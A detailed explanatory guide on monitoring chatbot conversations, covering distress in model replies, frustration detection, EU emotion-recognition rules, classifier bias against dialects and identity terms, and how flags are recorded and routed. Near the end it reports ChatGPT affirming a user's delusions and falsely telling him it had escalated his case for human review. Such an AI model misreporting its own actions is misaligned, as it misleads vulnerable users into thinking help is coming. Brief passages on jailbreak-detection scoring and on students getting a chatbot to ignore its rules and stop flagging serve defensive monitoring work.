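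Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each reply for negative emotional language on a scale from 0 to 10. A mild apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, open despair about failing scores around 5, and an incoherent breakdown scores 9 or 10. To check the scoring, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rescore 260 replies. The two models' scores were within one point of each other on 78 percent of these replies, with a correlation of 0.79. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so an operator copying this method should also have people score a sample.

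Google's Gemma 3 had the highest scores. In conversations with seven rejections, the 27-billion-parameter version reached a score of 5 or more over 70 percent of the time, and its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. One reply that scored 6 included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Google's Gemini models also had elevated scores. For all other models, including Claude and GPT models, fewer than 1 percent of replies scored 5 or more.

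The researchers traced the difference to *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar amounts of negative emotion. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

To reduce frustration in Gemma's replies, Soligo and colleagues collected calm replies by adding reassuring sentences to the prompts, then deleted those sentences. They paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated replies with calm ones to the same puzzles and trained the model to prefer the calm ones. The share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Training on calm replies alone had failed. But when the researchers had the retrained model continue extremely distressed replies, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

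Researchers can test only the emotion a chatbot expresses. The study doesn't settle whether the text reflects an internal state, an act or a pattern copied from human writing. Measurements inside Gemma suggest that the training reduced its internal signs of negative emotion as well as the words. The researchers caution that in a more capable model, such training might hide the signs without removing their cause, and reviewers would lose a useful warning.

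Toxicity scores would miss most of these replies, since a statement like "I am clearly failing" insults only the chatbot itself. An operator that checks for them may also find frustrated customers, because a person who keeps typing "No, that's not right" is repeatedly rejecting the chatbot's answers, as the researchers did.

### Tone of voice

Many conversations are now spoken, and a caller's voice can make their mood obvious even when their words don't, as in "I'd like to change my appointment". Software that works from a transcript doesn't have access to the tone of voice. Newer models process the audio directly, so in principle they could detect the caller's mood from it.

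In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested eight of these models on 353 tasks. A speech generator read out each task four times, once for each combination of neutral or frustrated wording and neutral or frustrated voice. The researchers then asked each model to ignore the words and say whether the voice was neutral or frustrated.

When the wording was neutral, no model recognized the frustration in the voice in more than 3.1 percent of recordings. But seven of the eight models detected strong anger performed by actors in 73 to 100 percent of recordings, and the eighth in 21 percent. The models were supposed to ignore the wording, but they labeled a neutral voice "frustrated" in 40 to 75 percent of cases when the words expressed frustration.

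The vocal frustration was mild, and people had trouble detecting it too. Ten listeners classified 65.3 percent of short excerpts correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They heard frustration in 56 percent of the frustrated excerpts and 25 percent of the neutral ones. The models did no better than guessing on the same excerpts.

Some information about frustration in the voice reaches the models. In the two models whose internals the researchers could examine, a simple classifier applied to an early stage of audio processing picked the frustrated recording from a pair about two-thirds of the time. The signal was weaker or absent by the time the models answered. For some models, the voice made a difference only when the words also expressed frustration.

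The recordings were synthetic, in English and only one turn long, so real callers' emotions may be easier or harder to detect. For now, an operator that sends audio to such a model to find callers who sound fed up but use polite words will probably miss nearly all of them. The repetition that marked frustrated callers in the telephone study is a better clue, and it also shows up in a transcript.

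### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act also treats voice and text differently. It bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the European Commission's guidelines put inferring emotions from written text outside the ban. A summary by the law firm CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, also lists text among the examples that the ban doesn't cover.

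Under this ban, a school may therefore run software that looks for despair in what pupils type to a homework chatbot. It needs a medical or safety exception to run software that infers their emotions from their voices. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines also include systems that infer emotions from keystrokes, that is, from how someone types.

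Outside work and education, the EU AI Act allows emotion recognition but regulates it. Since 2 August 2026, operators have had to tell people when they are exposed to it, according to the European Commission. For example, a shop that analysed customers' voices for anger would have to tell them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the notice must come no later than the first interaction, and that the Act classifies these systems as high-risk unless it bans them.

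The notice duty doesn't apply to text-only systems either, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. A telephone service that transcribes speech and looks for frustration only in the words would seem to count as text-only, but adding a score for tone of voice would bring it under the rules.

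## Errors that fall on particular groups, languages and kinds of speech

### What 95 percent accuracy can hide

Error rates are usually averages over all users, and a tool with a good average can still treat some of them badly. Suppose a shop's software checks 1,000 messages for abuse, and 120 of them are in a dialect:

| | Standard English | Dialect | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless messages | 800 | 100 | 900 |
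| Harmless messages flagged | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Abusive messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Abusive messages missed | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 12% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 89.2% | 95% |

The software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 messages, so it is 95 percent accurate. But it is three times as likely to flag a harmless message in dialect as a harmless one in standard English. The overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because so few of the messages are in dialect.

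Comparing a classifier's accuracy across groups doesn't always reveal that it wrongly flags one group more often. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. It was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3 percent) than on tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English (87.5 percent). Yet it labelled 46.3 percent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. These figures imply that human raters had called at least 87 percent of the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that labelled nearly every tweet in the dialect offensive would usually agree with them. An operator therefore needs the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for each group.

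Researchers have measured these differences mostly on tweets, Wikipedia comments and test sentences, not on chatbot conversations. The same causes probably apply to chatbots, but the exact rates may differ.

### Identity terms

An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, a set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments.

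If 9.6 percent of the comments were toxic, as in the study's test set, then 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58 percent, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation for "black" gives 11 percent, close to the average. A program that learns from such data can reduce its error by treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity, because that guess is right more often than not. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which probably made a five-word sentence more likely to be rated toxic.

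To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put many identity terms into the same templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". Only the group changes, so any difference in the scores must come from the identity term. They then added up the differences in false-alarm rate:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false-alarm rate over all the templates, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences with the term *t*. The sum is 0 if harmless sentences are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they name.

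To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the most affected terms among comments of similar length. The AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960, and the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

The error has persisted since that fix. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a test on text written by language models. Among the samples about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, including one about being glad to be gay. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two small general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents, but Gemma 2 did not.

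Newer and larger models seem to make this mistake less often, but some have the opposite problem with women. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English sentences written to test hate speech detectors. HateCheck is a *functional test*, which means it sorts its sentences into 29 kinds, such as threats, misspelled hate and harmless swearing, to show which kinds a detector gets wrong. Wang and Song used 421 templates that are identical across seven groups.

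All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences that pass) above 95 percent. On matched sentences, most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared, but the differences in misses remained. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 Preview labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike of one individual.

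Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about them that it had caught before. Policies written for guard models can have the same omission. The shop's racism policy lists only race, ethnicity, nationality and religion, so a model that applied it literally could also miss hateful sentences about immigrants.

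All four models come from Chinese developers, and Wang and Song did not test any from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Dialect

Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95 percent.

Much of this bias comes from the human ratings. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers, three-quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend someone. The workers said yes for 42.5 percent of the tweets, while another group, who saw a note about the dialect, said yes for 33.1 percent. A classifier trained on ratings made without the note learns the raters' mistakes. The classifier's 46.3 percent false-alarm rate probably understates the true rate, because a flag on a harmless tweet counted as correct whenever the raters had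 made the same mistake.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still show the bias in language models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in two versions with identical content, one in standard English and one in African American English, and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15 points on average, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine models.

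In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. Names associated with Black people made the models call someone aggressive just 1.2 points more often. An operator can easily remove names from transcripts before scoring them, but removing a dialect would require rewriting the message.

The result for anger also holds for real tweets. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used reference labels from African American annotators who were fluent in African American English. Measured against those labels, both GPT models and older classifiers produced false alarms for anger more than twice as often on African American English as on general American English. A company that used such a model to find angry customers would label many calm ones as angry, and most of the extra mistakes would affect Black customers.

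Older classifiers that operators still use have the bias too. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that Unitary's toxic-bert gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average.

The closest evidence on chatbot requests comes from prompts for image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects. An open filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6 percent of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation model caught 30.0 percent of the harmful prompts in standard English, but 3.1 points fewer in African American English and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English. It flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in standard English, so its problem with dialect is mainly that it misses more harmful prompts.

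To test whether unusual spelling alone caused the filters' errors, Kim and colleagues added enough random typos to the standard prompts to change them as much as the dialect did. The typos did not produce the same errors.

Neither Törnberg nor Kim and colleagues tested guard models such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard on dialect, so their results can't show whether these models do better.

The note about dialect that helped human raters may make a language model more biased. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that naming the dialect in the prompt increased models' bias when they judged the writers of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Changing the training works better. Kim and colleagues largely removed the bias from NSFW-T by retraining it on equal amounts of data from each dialect. They got most of the benefit from unbalanced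 data by drawing equally from every dialect in each training step, which is more practical when examples are scarce. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) describes another method, in which GPT-3 translates tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labels the translation harmless, the researchers relabel the original as harmless before training.

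### Reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

Software that reacts to a slur will also flag reclaimed uses, in which people apply it to their own group with affection or pride.

*Policy Over Purpose* tested current tools on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that Black people, gay people or women have reclaimed. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, and most of the tools were less accurate than a program that labeled every post "reclaimed". They did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black people. One tool, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, which may be partly because its makers designed it for requests to a chatbot rather than social media posts.

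Adding an exception to the policy raised ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses of slurs from 0.45 to 0.64. But it lowered the scores ShieldGemma gave to genuine abuse as well as to reclaimed uses, by an average of 0.06 and 0.13 respectively, so some real attacks would now fall below the threshold.

These posts may also have no correct label. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected labels from members of the communities concerned, who often disagreed with one another. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) reports no clear improvement from having software infer from Italian and Spanish tweets and profiles whether the author was LGBTQ+, although knowing who wrote a post ought to help. A shop that tried this would be guessing its customers' sexual orientation to judge their language, which seems more harmful than most of the messages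 it would flag.

Slang can cause false alarms even when it contains no reclaimed slur. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of harmless queer slang, one classifier labeled 7.8 percent of the examples toxic, and a second classifier labeled 31.2 percent toxic.

Quoted abuse is probably a bigger problem for a customer-service chatbot. A customer who complains that a driver said "people like you steal" has to repeat the insult to report it. Responses that challenge hate, known as *counterspeech*, also often quote what they object to. Of 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly labelled 27 (16 percent) as hateful, according to Wang and Song. The model's explanations identified the words as quotations but still treated them as objectionable.

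The smallest Qwen3Guard model did far worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) found that it flagged about 65 percent of counterspeech and 52 percent of reclaimed slurs. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells a rival approach to detection, and they argue that existing tools judge messages too much by their words. However, they published their code and all their results.

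The shop's policy has an exception, S1, for customers who report a racist remark. Neither paper tested whether an exception like that reduces false alarms on quoted abuse.

### Hate without slurs

"Funny how parcels only started disappearing when those families moved in" expresses hate implicitly, without a slur or insult for software to find. Hartmann and colleagues' review of Perspective cites a study in which the tool detected antisemitism only at a very basic level.

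Newer guards have improved here more than on any other error in this group. Sabadin and colleagues ran five tools on HateCheck's implicit hate and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counterspeech and denials of hateful claims. The English results were:

| Tool | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Multilingual toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% |
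| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6% | 26.2% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7% | 60.7% |

PolyGuard, a guard trained for 17 languages, missed almost nothing harmful but also flagged most of the harmless sentences. The larger Qwen3Guard balances these two errors better. The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so both guards would flag a much smaller share of ordinary messages.

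The Qwen3Guard figures are for loose mode. In strict mode, which also flags "controversial" messages, the small version flagged 78 to 85 percent of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages tested. An operator that switched to strict mode to catch more veiled racism would also end up flagging people who were objecting to racism.

Even the best tools did much worse than people. PolyGuard's AUC for ranking implicit hate above the harmless sentences was 0.87, while individual English annotators had a balanced accuracy of 0.99. The English test set keeps only sentences on which most annotators had agreed, so the human figure is higher than it would be on real messages.

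### Other languages and mixed text

The improvement did not reach every language. Native speakers wrote or checked versions of HateCheck in ten other languages, and the two larger guards got these results on six of the eleven:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, implicit hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, implicit hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
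| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing, so the larger model widened the gap between these two languages and the rest. Native speakers could still classify the sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. Training on a language isn't enough either, because PolyGuard's 17 languages include both Arabic and Hindi.

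Hindi would look like the best-served language in the table if only false alarms were reported. The word list did even better on that measure, with no false alarms in Hindi, but it also missed all the hate. It matched nothing because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters, as is much informal Hindi online.

Sabadin and colleagues advise platforms to send uncertain cases in languages that detectors handle poorly to reviewers who speak those languages, and not to treat a lack of flags as evidence that nothing harmful happened. A shop with many Arabic-speaking customers and no Arabic-speaking reviewers should assume it doesn't know how much abuse its chatbot receives.

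Many people also mix languages within a message, as in "Mera refund kahan hai, this is ridiculous", where the Hindi means "Where is my refund". According to Sabadin and colleagues, most safety evaluations don't include mixed-language text, and error rates on it are largely unknown. Their test covers Hindi in Latin letters but not Hindi mixed with English. It also leaves out languages with very little training data, where results may well be worse.

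### Testing the operator's own tools

HateCheck is free, but its sentences look like social media posts and may be in a model's training data. An operator can write its own chatbot messages that differ only in the group named, such as "I'm a [group] customer and my parcel is late", and add quoted insults, translation requests and the chatbot's own refusals. To test for dialect bias, it could ask dialect speakers to rewrite a few hundred real, harmless messages in their dialect, then count the pairs in which only the rewritten version is flagged. This test needs no information about customers' race.

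The test also has to be large enough to distinguish real differences from luck. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10 percent and the operator tests 100 messages in each, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 points on average through luck alone. With about 200 messages per language, the operator has an 80 percent chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others'. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 messages per language. Twenty sentences made from one template provide much less evidence than twenty separate ones, because a tool that gets one wrong will often get them all wrong.

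## How a flag is recorded and sent to a person

### The tagged transcript

This invented excerpt shows what the tagged transcript for the refund conversation might look like. R1 is the shop's rule against insulting a protected group, and R2 is its rule against asking the chatbot to do so.

| Turn | Speaker | Category | Score | Threshold | Classifier version | Reviewer outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
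| 2 | User | Harassment | 0.64 | 0.50 | v3 | Correct flag, no action |
| 4 | User | Harassment | 0.41 | 0.50 | v3 | (no flag) |
| 4 | User | Hate | 0.91 | 0.50 | v3 | Correct flag, breaks R1 and R2 |
| 5 | Model | Hate | 0.56 | 0.50 | v3 | Wrong flag, refusal |

The turn number lets the reviewer go straight to the flagged message, but the trouble may have started in another turn. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a system for detecting risk of self-harm or violence on 400 conversations in which licensed psychologists had judged every user turn. In the 264 unsafe conversations, the first turn the system flagged matched the psychologists' judgment only 55.3 percent of the time. Reviewers should therefore read the turns before and after the flagged one.

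The speaker field shows whether the problem is with the customer or the product. The category helps the operator choose a reviewer, since someone who usually reviews racist jokes may not be the right person for a message about suicide.

An auditor who has the score and the threshold can work out what the software would have flagged at a different threshold. At 0.60, it would have dropped the mistaken flag on turn 5 and kept the two correct ones. At 0.40, it would have added a harassment flag to turn 4. The auditor can identify added flags only if the operator also stores scores that didn't lead to a flag.

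Recording the classifier version with each flag helps an auditor tell whether a change in the number of flags came from users or from the software. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, for example, the number of prompts rated toxic in a fixed test set fell by nearly half.

The auditor can calculate precision from the outcomes, which is two out of three here, but can't calculate recall because nobody reviewed the turns that the software didn't flag. If the record also includes the times of the flag and the review, the auditor can count the flags that nobody opened and measure the delay before each of the others was reviewed.

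### What OpenAI returns, and what datasets publish

A developer who uses OpenAI's combined service gets part of this record with each reply. The response contains one moderation object for the input and another for the output. Each object has an overall flag and, for each category, a yes or no, a score, and a list of the input types (text or image) the score is based on.

Without the list of input types, a score of 0 can be misread. For an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for hate because that category doesn't cover images. If an operator stored only the score, the record would suggest that the service had checked the image for hate and found none. If a moderation step fails, the object contains an error instead of scores, and the operator should store that error rather than a zero.

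The operator has to add the turn number, its own threshold and the reviewer's outcome. It may also have to add the model version, since the model field in OpenAI's sample result contains only "omni-moderation-latest".

The input object may also cover more than one turn, because OpenAI describes it as scoring the model's input, and developers often send the earlier turns along with the new message. If the service scores all these turns together, the racist joke in turn 4 could raise the input score for the rest of the conversation. An operator that wants one score per turn can send each message separately to the standalone moderation service.

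Some research datasets contain similar records. *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a 2023 collection of a million conversations, includes OpenAI's moderation results. *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the 2025 extension of WildChat, stores results from both OpenAI's model and Detoxify for each turn of its 4.7 million conversations. It has no field for a reviewer's decision, so researchers can't tell from the dataset how many flags were right.

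*sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection of 244,484 publicly shared conversations, reports that by September Detoxify had scored 79.9 percent of the turns and OpenAI's model 57.4 percent. OpenAI's model was scoring the file in order, so some chatbots were overrepresented in its results. An operator that runs a new classifier on old transcripts will have the same problem until the job is finished, and shouldn't count unscored turns as harmless before then.

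### From turn scores to one conversation flag

Reviewers usually open whole conversations, so the operator needs a rule for turning many scores into one flag. Three simple rules give different results for these invented conversations:

| Harassment scores of the user turns | Highest score (flag above 0.5) | Turns above 0.5 (flag at 2) | Running total (flag above 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threat: 0.05, 0.05, 0.92, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92, flag | 1, no flag | 1.12, no flag |
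| Eight sneering messages, 0.40 each | 0.40, no flag | 0, no flag | 3.20, flag |
| Forty polite messages, 0.05 each | 0.05, no flag | 0, no flag | 2.00, flag |

Using the highest score of any turn is the best of these rules for threats and suicidal messages, because one turn is enough to trigger a flag. WildChat uses a version of this rule, counting a conversation as toxic if either tool flagged any turn. The rule misses steady, low-level abuse, and it is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation the longer the conversation gets.

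Requiring two flagged turns instead of one reduces those false alarms. In the earlier example of a harmless 20-turn conversation, it lowers the chance of a mistaken flag from 18 to 1.7 percent. But this rule would miss a customer who makes a single threat.

A running total of scores flags the sneering customer, but it also flags anyone who talks for long enough. Averaging the scores removes the effect of length but hides persistence. Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that if every turn has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however long the conversation lasts. Eight sneering messages scored 0.40 each would average 0.40, the same as one.

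Corll's own rule, designed to catch people trying to talk a chatbot out of its instructions, combines the highest score with persistence. In its basic form, it is:

highest score + 0.45 × share of turns that look suspicious

Corll scores turns with lists of phrases and counts any turn above 0 as suspicious. A classifier gives even polite messages a small score, so an operator using one would need a minimum score for suspicious messages, such as 0.3. If all eight sneering messages count as suspicious, that conversation gets 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, which is above the 0.7 at which the software flags a conversation. The full formula adds bonuses for several kinds of suspicious content, for rising scores and for near-identical messages, but the total cannot exceed 1.

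In Corll's test, the rule caught 90.8 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless conversations. Corll assembled nearly all the attack conversations from existing attack sentences, so real attacks may be harder to catch. Some missed attacks began with harmless turns, which lowered the share of suspicious turns.

A monitor can also let old scores fade. *AERIC* (2026) describes one that does this while a chatbot is still writing its reply. At each step, it adds 0.3 times the new score to 0.7 times the previous result. This is still an average, so the sneering messages would never push it above 0.40. Adding the full new score to 0.7 times the previous result would give a fading total instead. With a threshold of 0.9, the sneering customer would trigger a flag on the fourth message, at 1.01, and the threat would trigger one immediately, at 0.98. The polite customer would never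 get above 0.17. That threshold happens to suit these three examples, but real conversations would be less clear-cut.

Averages can still be useful for comparing chatbots. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model scored each reply together with the user message before it, and the average closely tracked the model's scores for whole conversations. But these separate scores don't reflect how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange, as the paper acknowledges, and combining them can't restore that context.

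### Alerts, transfers and account histories

A tag in a stored transcript may go unread for days. In urgent cases, the operator can send an email, put an alert on a dashboard or act within the conversation.

According to *Beyond Simulations* (2026), the mental health chatbot Ash uses a separate classifier to check what users type for signs of suicide risk and self-harm. When the classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows the user a banner with crisis resources and direct ways to reach human support. The system also monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The banner works at any hour, but the person in crisis has to decide to use it.

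In customer service, the software can transfer a frustrated customer to a live agent, ideally with the transcript so that the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again. Short answers make frustration hard to detect from a transcript. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested models on real calls to an automated clinical phone service. On 55 short turns, the models that worked from transcripts missed 18 to 23 frustrated turns and raised at most 5 false alarms. A caller who says only "no" and "fine" could therefore stay with the automated system for a long time. The software should transfer anyone who asks for a person, whatever their frustration score.

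Some patterns appear only across conversations. If a customer starts a new chat every day and sends one racist message in each, a running total for each conversation restarts from zero each time. To connect such messages, developers can attach a *safety identifier*, a code that stands for one user, to each request they send to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating this code by hashing (scrambling) the username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original.

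If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it can block that identifier from its models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block would be hard to undo. The developer has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, which gives the shop a good reason to send identifiers.

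User reports can reveal problems that classifiers miss, such as a chatbot politely agreeing with a racist remark. But these reports often arrive among ordinary support requests, so someone has to recognise them.

### Who receives the alerts in schools

Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the non-profit Khan Academy, has two levels of alert. According to Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?*, standard alerts cover content such as profanity and light bullying and go to the student's teacher. Admin alerts cover content such as violent threats and signs of self-harm and go to the teacher and any administrators on the district's alert list.

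That list starts empty, so only teachers receive the serious alerts until someone adds an administrator. Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* says all alerts to teachers have the same format, whatever the severity. A teacher who gets several emails a week about swearing could easily leave one about self-harm unopened.

An admin alert requires a high-confidence score from OpenAI's moderation tool, so a student's message that only hints at suicide might score too low to trigger one. The message might then reach only the teacher, or nobody.

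The recipient also depends on how the student got access to Khanmigo. If a parent provided it, the alert goes to the parent. If a school district did, the alert goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, outside assignments, to the primary teachers of all the student's district-synced classes. Co-teachers and parents linked to a district student's account get no alert, but the parents can find the flagged content in the chat history.

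MagicSchool, another company that sells AI tools to schools, sets its alert levels by subject. Its *Student Moderations* lists self-harm, threats, violent anger and hopelessness as "urgent", for prompt attention from a counsellor or administrator. Hate speech, sexual content and sustained abuse of a named person are "flagged", for a teacher to read when there is time. Frustration with an assignment triggers no alert. Districts can't move a category from one level to the other, so even a school with a serious racism problem can't have hate speech treated as urgent.

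Districts can choose who gets the alert emails, and MagicSchool recommends a group address. This helps when one person is ill or leaves, though everyone in the group may assume that somebody else has replied. MagicSchool monitors messages at all hours, but the district's own procedures determine what happens after an alert.

Flint, a third school service, does more to ensure that every alert has a recipient. Each school moderator covers certain grade levels, and Flint won't save a list of moderators that leaves any grade level uncovered. Class moderators receive alerts only about their own class. Self-harm alerts always go out immediately, and moderators can't switch them off.

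For everything else, a school can choose immediate emails or hourly, daily or weekly summaries. Flint also gives each flag a severity, by default "high" for violence and self-harm and "moderate" for hate, but severity affects only the order of flags on the review page. If a school chooses weekly summaries, an email about a threat of violence could therefore wait until Monday at 7 a.m.

Flint's review page shows the flagged message, the two messages before it, the reply, and the student's other flags that term. The reviewer can open the full conversation, choose one of four outcomes and add a note. Flint keeps a history of who made each change. No outcome is specifically for cases where the software was wrong. "Reviewed – no follow-up needed" could describe either a false alarm or a real but minor insult, so a school can't calculate precision from the outcomes alone.

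Flint's chatbot, Sparky, flags messages itself as it replies, so it can use the context of the conversation. However, a student who got Sparky to ignore its rules might also stop it from flagging. A separate classifier would be a useful backup.

### Flags that reach nobody

Over nearly a month of conversations in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, to believe that he had discovered a new form of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

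Adler used the classifiers from OpenAI's research with MIT to analyze ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85 percent of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed Brooks's "uniqueness". Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

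These flags come from Adler's later analysis. Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations, so there may have been no flags for anyone to read at the time. The percentages would also be easier to interpret with figures for ordinary conversations, since chatbots agree with people about harmless things too. Still, the rates were so high that even a crude count would have picked out these conversations.

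When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later said that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". Both claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and has no access to information about automatic flags.

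This failure is particularly harmful because a user who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A shop could also give its chatbot a way to contact staff, and have it promise a transfer only after the software confirms one.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact. The personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He then asked support to escalate his case immediately to the safety or legal team, and got a general message about chatbots' errors. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no better result, according to Adler. Brooks has since sued OpenAI (*Amended Complaint*, 2025).

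A report can also fail after someone has recognised that it is serious. The *Complaint* (2026) in another lawsuit, *Doe v. OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI called a woman's report about a user "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but then neither followed up nor restricted the user's account.

The most detailed allegations about unused flags come from Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. It also alleges that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

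If those figures are right, the highest score, a count and a running total would each have identified Adam as at risk. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent messages for human review, but chose not to for suicide and self-harm. It also alleges that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0 percent for self-harm, although that category covers images. A reviewer who saw only the latest score would have had no warning, which is a strong argument for including earlier flags in every alert.

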